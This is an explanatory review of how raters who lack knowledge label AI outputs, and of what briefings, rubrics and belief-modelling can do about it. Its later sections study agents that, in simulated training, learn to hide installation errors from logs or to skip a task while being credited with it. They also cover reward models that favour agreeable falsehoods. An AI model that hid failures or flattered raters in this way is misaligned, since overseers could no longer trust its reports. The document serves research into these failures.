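# Briefing human raters on facts they lack before they judge AI outputs

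## What raters do not know, and what a briefing can change

Companies that build AI chat systems pay people, called raters, to judge what the systems write. A rater reads a question and one or more AI answers, then records a label, which is a verdict such as "accurate" or "A is better than B". Developers use these labels to measure how good a system is and to train it, so a rater's mistake can affect the system's behaviour. Many mistakes happen because raters don't know enough about the subject. For example, raters judge medical advice without medical training, and some of their beliefs about medicine are false.

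An obvious remedy is to brief raters, which means giving them facts they lack before they judge. The briefing may come from a person, a reference work, an AI, or two AIs arguing opposite sides. A good briefing corrects errors, but it also gives whoever supplies it some control over the label. Most of the research on briefings is about which effect is stronger.

### From a label to a trained model

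The usual way to train on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes it in four steps. Raters rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They use the results to build a reward model, a second AI model that can score any output, including ones no rater saw. Then they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but bad labels still affect the language model.

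Most reward models rest on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a false answer because they share a misconception. The false answer then gets the higher score, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The formula has no term for truth. Everything downstream of it pushes the language model toward the false answer, and probably toward similar answers to similar questions.

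*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) follows this path with 266 common misconceptions. The researchers paired a persuasive answer endorsing each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, preferred the false answer 45% of the time on the hardest group. The researchers then generated 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to agree with the user, and used the reward model to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the falsehood, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth.

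Those models are old, and how much human labels are to blame is disputed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to check three large sets of human preferences for a pull toward answers that agree with the user. They found a weak pull, much of it where agreement was appropriate. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one dataset and 2.3 points against it in another. So the pull seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the developers ask of them.

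### Four sources of error

The simplest gap in a rater's knowledge is a missing fact. A patient on a telemedicine site asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. An AI replied that the surgery might improve it, though this was not guaranteed. A doctor on the site said it would not, because the condition usually results from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. Surgeons do perform lung reduction for emphysema of the lungs, which is a different condition, and a lay rater who does not know the difference has no reason to object to the AI's cautious-sounding reply.

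In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort AI answers by accuracy, then showed lay people a selection mixed with doctors' answers. The lay participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. Their self-rated understanding averaged 4.56 out of 5 for the low-accuracy answers and 4.32 for the doctors'. This makes the problem harder to solve by telling raters to look things up when unsure, because these raters had little sense of being unsure.

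A false belief about the subject does more damage than a gap in knowledge, because it biases the verdict in a particular direction. For example, antibiotics do not work on colds, but in a survey of 1,283 people, *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities*, 76.5% thought that they did and only 15.9% knew that they did not. The mistake is less common in rich countries, where an average of 44% made it across 13 studies in *Public knowledge, beliefs and behaviours related to antimicrobial resistance and antibiotics*, with a range from 13% to 86%. A rater who holds this belief will mark down an AI answer that correctly tells a patient with a cold not to take antibiotics.

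Raters can also be wrong about what the AI is able to do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rater who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a direct one along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safe one. The rater prefers the cliff road because it is quicker, assuming that the trained car will drive perfectly. The rater is right about the routes, but if the trained car is a little clumsy, it will go over the edge. The researchers built a formal model of such beliefs and, in a human study, changed people's preferences by changing what they believed about the agent's abilities.

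Raters can also be careless. One rater in a public dataset saw an AI reply that repeated the user's prompt word for word, and scored it 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The most likely explanation is that the rater did not read it properly the first time. A briefing will not fix carelessness, and a long one may give a hurried rater more to skim.

### Why more raters do not cure a shared false belief

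Careless slips tend to cancel out if enough people judge the same answer. The mathematics dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first of the jury theorems, a family of results about group decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). His theorem covers majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters err independently and that each is more likely right than wrong.

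Take five independent raters who are each right with probability p. Their majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each rater has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. But if a shared misconception leaves each rater only a 40% chance of being right on a particular question, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single rater, and the majority of 25 about 15%. Five people drawn at random from the South African survey would produce a correct majority about colds and antibiotics roughly 3% of the time.

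*Odds Law (2026)* gives the general result. Let S be everything the raters have in common on an item, and let p(S) be each rater's chance of being right given S. Assume their errors are otherwise independent. As the panel grows without limit, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. For example, if a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance of being right to 40% on one item in ten, the majority of even an infinite panel will be wrong on those items.

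Real panels are less accurate than panels of independent raters would be. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences, with about 5.5 ratings for each. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority of five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majorities were right 80.6% of the time. Shared false beliefs may not explain the whole shortfall, since some sentences are hard for everyone.

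The best argument for briefing is that it can improve a majority vote in a way that hiring more raters cannot. If one fact raises each of five raters' chances of answering a question correctly from 40% to 70%, the chance that their majority is correct rises from 32% to 84%. But if every rater reads the same misleading note, it becomes a shared cause of error that voting will not average out.

### Labels that no fact can settle

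Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose they compare two replies to a patient with a terminal illness, one that opens with the survival figures and one that opens with comfort. Both raters know the medicine and agree on how the patient will take each reply. They may still prefer different replies, because one cares more about candour and the other more about kindness.

Coyne separates the roles that raters play in such cases. Sometimes they supply evidence about a fact, and then it makes sense to select for expertise and take a majority on Condorcet's reasoning. At other times they represent the public, with some authority to decide how the system should behave, and the justification for taking a majority is fairness. Many real labels mix the two. Whether a reply is "harmful" depends partly on what the drug dose it recommends would do to a person and partly on how much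 risk one thinks adults should be free to take. A briefing can supply the pharmacology. If it also changes raters' views on acceptable risk, it would be a mistake to call that change a gain in accuracy.

A briefing may have no preference to shift. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect no settled preference. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored a stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and that in another 14 the raters had formed a preference on the spot, from whatever consideration was uppermost at the time. These counts cover only unstable labels; about a fifth of all the near-identical pairs they compared in PRISM were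 inconsistent. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers say it is an open question whether leaving them out would also produce a better reward model.

Briefing is worrying when raters have no prior view, because they will form one on the spot from the material at hand, which is the briefing.

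### Three kinds of briefing for one medical answer

Return to the AI's reply about lung surgery, and to a lay rater who must mark it accurate or inaccurate.

Background from a person or a reference work might be a three-line note explaining that subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin, that the air usually escapes from a collapsed lung, and that doctors drain it. The note need not mention the AI's reply, and the rater still has to work out that the reply is wrong. The choice of facts still matters, because a note that surgeons use lung reduction to treat emphysema would be true but would lead most lay raters to the wrong label.

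An AI assistant usually examines the reply itself. It can search the web, reason from selected passages and give a verdict with a degree of confidence. The designers decide how much of this the rater sees, and a rater who sees the verdict can copy it. Jain and colleagues tested several combinations, from search results alone to the full chain of reasoning.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite labels and the rater, whom experimenters call the judge, picks a side. One AI might defend the reply as suitably cautious because it promises nothing. The other would answer that the operation is for a different disease and that the patient may have a collapsed lung that needs draining now. Experimenters hope each side will expose what the other leaves out, so that the judge can reach the right verdict without already knowing any medicine.

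### How experiments measure the effect

Accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match a reference label, which is the answer the experimenters treat as correct. Shekar and colleagues got their reference labels from the four physicians, and Jain and colleagues got theirs from human raters of higher quality than the ones being tested. These labels are still judgments, although they are better than a layperson's guess.

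A single accuracy figure can hide a lot. Here is an invented case, in which a rater judges 100 answers with an assistant that is right about 80 of them:

| | Rater right without help | Rater right with help |
|---|---|---|
| 80 answers where the assistant is right | 56 | 68 |
| 20 answers where the assistant is wrong | 14 | 9 |
| All 100 answers | 70 | 77 |

The assistant helps overall, but where it is wrong, the rater gets 9 right with it, compared with 14 alone. This is over-reliance. Under-reliance is staying wrong where the assistant is right, as the rater does on 12 of the 80. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance more broadly, as accepting incorrect advice, whether or not the person would have been wrong anyway. The comparison with unaided raters is more useful here because it isolates the harm the assistant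 does.

A harmful reversal occurs when a rater changes a correct verdict to a wrong one after receiving information. To count these reversals, an experimenter needs each rater's verdict before and after receiving the information. Experiments that compare one group with help and another without do not provide both verdicts, and average accuracy can be higher in the group with help even if the help caused many harmful reversals, as long as it caused more corrections.

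If the rater in the table had an assistant that was right only half the time, and trusted it exactly as before, accuracy with help would fall to 65%, below the 70% that the rater manages alone. Help breaks even when the assistant is right 62.5% of the time. So the evidence on any kind of briefing has to show both whether accuracy rises and what happens when the information is wrong. An experiment with a helper that is nearly always right can show only the first. The second matters most in training, where a system is rewarded for whatever the rater approves, including a false answer backed by a persuasive argument.

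## How AI companies inform their raters

The most detailed public accounts of what AI companies tell their raters date from 2021 and 2022 and concern InstructGPT, WebGPT and GopherCite, three research systems that are long obsolete. Most of what is known about ordinary raters since then comes from journalists. OpenAI's more recent publications on medicine focus on doctors and written scoring criteria instead.

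### InstructGPT: standards but few facts

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, the researchers favoured candidates whose labels matched their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The test also covered sensitivity to offensive content, but not knowledge of any subject. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 17 had a degree and none had a doctorate.

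Under the published part of the instructions, outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A truthful output "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user", but the instructions don't help a rater recognise a false claim. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the output should reject the premise. Most raters would have already known that she didn't go to jail. A rater faced with a question about lung surgery was given no comparable fact.

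Raters could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. About a fifth of the prompts used to train the reward model were tasks such as summarising a given text, where the rater could check the output against the text.

OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". So during training, even a rater who had been given the background facts might still have preferred an answer they knew was false.

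### WebGPT and GopherCite: quotations beside the answer

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer citing them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its quotations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* that checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine, so OpenAI did not require raters to do any research. Raters judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer overall. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

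A claim counted as "supported" if it had a reliable reference behind it or was common knowledge. The common-knowledge criterion leaves room for shared misconceptions. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds, and thinks everyone knows it, could mark that claim as supported without any source. It is also unclear how closely raters read the quotations. For most of the project, they could skip every step except the final choice on 90% of comparisons, and OpenAI used only that choice in training.

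WebGPT chose the quotations, which gave it some control over the verdict. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

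OpenAI used a different method when it compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. It removed the references, hired new raters and asked them to look up any claim that was not obvious to them. This lets raters choose the sources instead of the AI, but it depends on them noticing what they don't know. A rater with a false belief may find a false claim obvious and not look it up.

DeepMind's GopherCite answered questions with word-for-word quotations from pages that Google Search had found. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters judged whether each reply was plausible, meaning reasonable in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters who happened to know that an answer was false had to mark it as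 unsupported. For training, DeepMind kept only raters whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85% of a test set.

The researchers then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had people judge the same answers in two ways. When raters saw the quotations, they marked 59.3% of the answers as both plausible and supported. In the second evaluation, raters instead saw the dataset's own lists of correct and incorrect answers, and marked only 22.4% as truthful.

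GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true. But they had been asked whether the quotation supported the answer, and in a sense the slogan does. Menick and colleagues also point out that requiring a quotation works against the truth here, because a correct answer has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

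Citations have since become common in AI products, but neither of these rating procedures is much evidence of how companies brief raters today.

### Gemini: raters told not to skip

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who rated Google's Gemini for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed the story, the old rule was to skip a prompt if the rater lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new rule read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing or if it involved harmful content that required a consent form.

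Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question. A contractor with no scientific background could previously skip it, but now had to rate the answer, and the guidance as reported provided no background on cardiology. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass tasks to someone better suited to them.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only what they understood.

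That defence assumes that people can tell which parts they understand. The lay participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiment could not do this with medical answers. The contractors' notes could help if Google gave less weight to the ratings they accompany, but Google does not mention this in its reported reply. The raters' mistakes can still influence what Google releases if engineers use the ratings to decide whether a new version is better, even though the ratings have no direct effect on the algorithms.

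Later reporting has focused more on pay and job security than on what raters know. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security. A person working with the raters estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 contract AI workers in all. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about pay.

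Raters' working conditions matter because a briefing takes time to read. OpenAI paid WebGPT's raters by the hour and let them spend ten minutes on a comparison. By contrast, Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* recounts Bloomberg's finding that contractors reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, worked very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

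### Specialists and the rubrics they write

A company can hire raters who already know the subject instead of briefing lay raters. But specialists are scarce, and a developer may want to test thousands of answers from every new model. Specialists can write down once what a good answer should contain, and others can then apply these criteria, known as a rubric, as often as they like.

OpenAI took this route with HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, by the count in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An AI model checks an answer against each criterion separately, and the score is

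$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

*HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a public version of the test, illustrates this with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid to start insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that earned all 22 points but lost 8 for making up a side effect would score (22 − 8)/22, or about 64%.

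A rubric is a very directive kind of briefing. For the question about air under the skin, a doctor might write "States that lung reduction surgery does not treat this condition". A lay rater could apply that criterion correctly without knowing why it was true. But some criteria don't supply the knowledge needed to apply them. A rater has to know which clinical information is real to decide whether an answer invents any, and a criterion that only asks for that decision leaves a lay rater without this knowledge.

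Whoever writes a rubric also decides what counts. In HealthBench, about 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, so an answer can gain a lot by being more complete. This may partly explain why physicians who wrote answers without AI help scored 0.13, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.49. And if a criterion is medically wrong, every grader who follows it will make the same mistake.

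### How far the doctors agree

OpenAI checked its AI grader by having physicians judge answers against 34 of HealthBench's criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

The AI grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader gives a verdict wrongly or misses a case that called for it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A coin toss would get about 0.46 on these data. OpenAI concluded that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

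Later work has largely confirmed these figures. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the same grader and physicians' criteria to score 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, found a macro F1 of 0.707 on a sample of OpenAI's data. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians judged the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6%. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. The project also tested AI graders on a small part of the English data, where they scored about 0.67 against the physicians, somewhat lower than the 0.73 the physicians scored against one another.

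Missing information seems to explain some of the disagreement. Other physicians had sorted the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the patient had left out something relevant or phrased the question ambiguously. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no marked uncertainty. So doctors can lack facts too, though about the patient rather than medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling these gaps when designing test cases, but that might help only a little, since the type of uncertainty accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

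They also looked at whether doctors disagreed less within their own specialty, and found no effect. But they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases the doctor had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. It remains unclear whether a company needs cardiologists to grade cardiology questions or whether any doctor will do.

OpenAI has since added more review by doctors. In April 2026 it released HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult tasks from clinical work, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). At least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenMFM's summary for medical staff.

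### Why agreement does not settle the matter

Companies usually report how often raters agree, which is much easier to measure than how often they are right. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and WebGPT's 73%, although only WebGPT's had quotations to read. The tasks were too different for this to show that quotations have no effect. Agreement reveals little about quality. Raters who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer, and a second group of InstructGPT raters, hired without the screening test, agreed more often (77.3%) than the screened raters.

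Choosing raters who agree with the researchers has a similar weakness. It screens out careless raters, but it favours those who share the researchers' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

Companies rarely publish raters' accuracy with and without a briefing, which would show whether the briefing works. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make raters' feedback more accurate and consistent, but they report no such comparison. GopherCite's two evaluations come closest, but DeepMind changed both the question and the information, so the gap between 59.3% and 22.4% cannot be attributed to either change alone. Companies may well have run better tests in private. The published comparisons of raters with and without background notes or AI-gathered evidence come from research experiments, not from accounts of everyday commercial rating.

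## Mathematical models of how raters' mistaken beliefs affect training

Researchers have worked out mathematically, for simplified cases, how a rater's mistaken belief changes the system that developers train on the labels. In their models, the AI is an agent that takes a series of actions, and the rater compares records of what it did. Some models concern false beliefs about what the agent has done, and others concern false beliefs about what it will be able to do after training.

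### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who judge an agent from an incomplete record, such as a log file. In their model, a history x is everything that happens in one attempt at a task. Its return G(x) is how good the attempt is by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation o, such as the log, and has to guess which history lies behind it. B(x | o) is the probability that the rater gives to history x after seeing o. The apparent return is an average over the histories that the rater considers possible:

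$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_x B(x \mid o)\, G(x)$$

When the rater compares two attempts, the usual preference formula applies, with apparent returns in place of scores and a constant that sets how reliably the rater picks the attempt that looks better. Developers who use ordinary RLHF treat the labels as if the rater had seen everything. With enough labels, their reward model learns the apparent return, and training favours the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest apparent return.

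Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. An attempt that looks better than it is has an overestimation error equal to the difference, and one that looks worse has an underestimation error. If E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under the policy, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the policy that training selects with the truly best policy. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the selected policy has a higher apparent return and a larger overestimation error. In overjustification, it has a smaller underestimation error but a lower true return, because the agent gives up something of value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last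 week's work in detail, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan.

Suppose that training selects a policy that is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look the best. If the same history always produces the same observation, at least one of the two failures must occur. This is because moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.

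### An agent that can hide its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A failed attempt loses the agent 5 points, or 6 if it keeps the error message out of the log. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

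The table shows the true and apparent returns in two situations. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater is undecided about silent logs (h = 0.5). In the other, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the rater is suspicious (h = 0.9).

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
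|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try to install it and log any error. But the agent looks better to the rater if it hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Half of the attempts succeed and score 11. The other half fail and leave a silent log, which the rater values at −2, midway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The rater's average is therefore 4.5, although the true average is 3.0.

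When an attempt to install CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop without trying. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a suspicious rater scores it very low because they assume that most silent logs hide failures. Training therefore produces overjustification, in which the agent tries the installation anyway and logs the errors, because the errors at least prove that it hid nothing.

A note warning raters that agents often hide failures would help in the first situation. Once h exceeds 5/6, honest logging looks better to raters than hiding, and in simulated training runs the agent's behaviour switched at exactly this point. In the second situation, raising h from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the true return only from −3.4 to −2.5. No value of h makes training select stopping, whose true return is 1. An attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better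 one if it succeeds, so it always looks better on average.

A general warning changes how the rater reads every silent log, including those where the agent hid nothing. Showing the rater the suppressed error message would solve the problem in both situations, because the rater could then tell the two histories apart. Lang and colleagues also prove that apparent and true returns are equal if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. They call this condition unrealistic, and meeting it would require a new briefing each time training changed the policy.

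Even a rater who chose labels strategically could not always get an agent to aim for the best outcome. Suppose the agent can aim for outcome a, b or c, where c is the best, b and c look identical, and an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. If the labels favour a, the agent aims for a. If they favour the appearance that b and c share, it aims for b rather than c, because b produces that appearance every time.

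### Correcting for a belief instead of changing it

Developers could account for a rater's mistaken belief when they interpret the label, without correcting the belief itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training rewards the hand for being in that position. But if the developers know that a rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can conclude that the rater approves of grasping and reward that instead.

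The method also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it, such as a lay person reading a medical answer. It describes behaviour by features, such as "contains a security flaw". For each feature i, λᵢ(x) is how strongly it is really present in history x, εᵢ(o) is how strongly the rater believes it is present after seeing o, and Rᵢ is how much the rater values it. The true return and the rater's score are

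$$G(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\, R_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{rater}}(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

The developers have the scores. If they also know what the rater believed each time, they can solve the second equation for the values Rᵢ. They then put those values into the first equation to score what the agent really did.

Suppose a rater values working code at 2 points and a security flaw at −5. The rater overlooks the flaw in one working program and scores it 2, but spots a similar flaw in another working program and scores that one −3. Developers who know what the rater noticed can subtract the first score from the second, find that a flaw is worth −5, and correct the first score to −3. They could not do this with only the first program, because a rater who overlooked the flaw would give the same score whether they hated security flaws or loved them.

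More generally, the method needs the rater to notice every kind of serious flaw at least sometimes. Precisely, it must be possible to build every real combination of features by adding and subtracting combinations that the rater believes occur. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds could still meet this condition. If the rater objects to useless treatments in other answers, the developers can learn this objection from those labels and apply it to an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold.

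Lang and colleagues had already tested a simpler version on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. In one example, an agent can install the package NumPy quietly, install it with a long log that the rater dislikes, or skip it. The true values of these options are 3, 2.5 and 1. A successful quiet installation leaves the same log as skipping. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, ordinary training teaches the agent to skip the package and be credited with installing it. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce the long log. Ordinary training never teaches the quiet installation, however sure the rater is, because skipping always looks better to the rater. When the researchers built the rater's belief into the training, the agent installed NumPy quietly in both cases.

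The same correction failed in the CUDA example when the installation had a 50% chance of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two cases and are consistent with a rater who places a high value on suppressing errors. When the chance of success was 10%, the corrected training found the best policy, but the same ambiguity remained in theory, and the researchers attributed the result to luck.

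### What developers would need to know about the rater

The correction depends on knowing what each rater believed about each item. Raters' beliefs differ, and developers can't tell from a label alone what the rater believed. Someone who gives a low mark to "Don't take antibiotics for a cold" may think antibiotics would work, or may know they don't and dislike the curt tone. If developers mistake a fair complaint about tone for a false belief about antibiotics, their correction will teach the model the wrong thing. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without further assumptions, one can't infer both how a person chooses and what they value from their choices.

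If the labels leave no ambiguity, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large, however, when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish the outcomes that matter.

The developers can also use a broader model that does not match the rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that this works if the broader model can reproduce every combination of true returns and scores that the exact model allows, and if the labels still leave no ambiguity. A model that allows more possibilities is more likely to include the right one but harder to narrow down.

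A practical proposal is to use two large AI models. One would read the full record of what the agent did, and the other would stand in for the rater and see only what the rater saw. Developers would fit a simple scoring rule that predicts the rater's scores from the stand-in's internal activity, then apply that rule to the internal activity of the model that reads the full record.

The hardest part is getting the stand-in to miss the same things as the rater. When the rater lacks only information, developers can withhold it from the stand-in too. When the rater lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the stand-in to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version saved earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. Prompting may change what a model writes without changing its internal activity, and there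 is evidence that a model can represent the truth internally while writing something false.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can see and understand everything an agent did and still give a label that harms training. The rater in Dandekar and colleagues' cliff-road example does so by expecting the trained car to drive perfectly. The researchers' model has the rater judge each action by what the agent is likely to do next. The usual preference formula applies, with αS(σ) as the score of a short clip of behaviour σ, where

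$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A_b(s_t, a_t)$$

Here sₜ is the agent's situation at step t and aₜ is the action it takes. The constant α sets how consistently the rater picks the better clip, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. The rater's belief enters through the advantage A_b(s, a), which is Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s). Q_b(s, a) is the total reward the rater expects if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as the rater believes it will. V_b(s) is the total the rater expects if the agent behaves that way from situation s onward.

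On the cliff road, Q_b is high for a rater who expects flawless driving and low for one who expects the car to swerve occasionally, because the car may still have a long way to drive along the edge after the clip ends. Two older models of preferences leave out the rater's expectations. One counts only the rewards earned during the clip, and the other assumes that the agent will act perfectly afterwards.

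The paper also reduces the problem to a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a risky action that leads to a win or a loss. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the agent loses with probability q, the risky action is worth 1 − 2q. A rater who thinks q is 0.1 values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If q is actually 0.7, this preference trains the agent to take an action worth −0.4. If the rater instead thinks q is high when it is low, the rater's preference trains a capable agent to be too cautious.

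### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. They start from a fixed set of pairs of clips and ask which labels would produce the best trained agent. An ideal belief is one that leads the rater to give those labels. It is ideal for training and need not be an accurate belief about the agent. If the rater's value for one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, and J* is the expected return of the best agent that any labels on these pairs could produce, then the expected return J of the agent trained on the rater's labels satisfies

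$$J \geq J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The result assumes that each clip shows a single action and that the rater always prefers the clip they believe is better (an infinite α). The agent must also be tabular, meaning it stores a separate choice for each situation and does not generalise between situations. Training must produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation and whose choices are consistent with every label.

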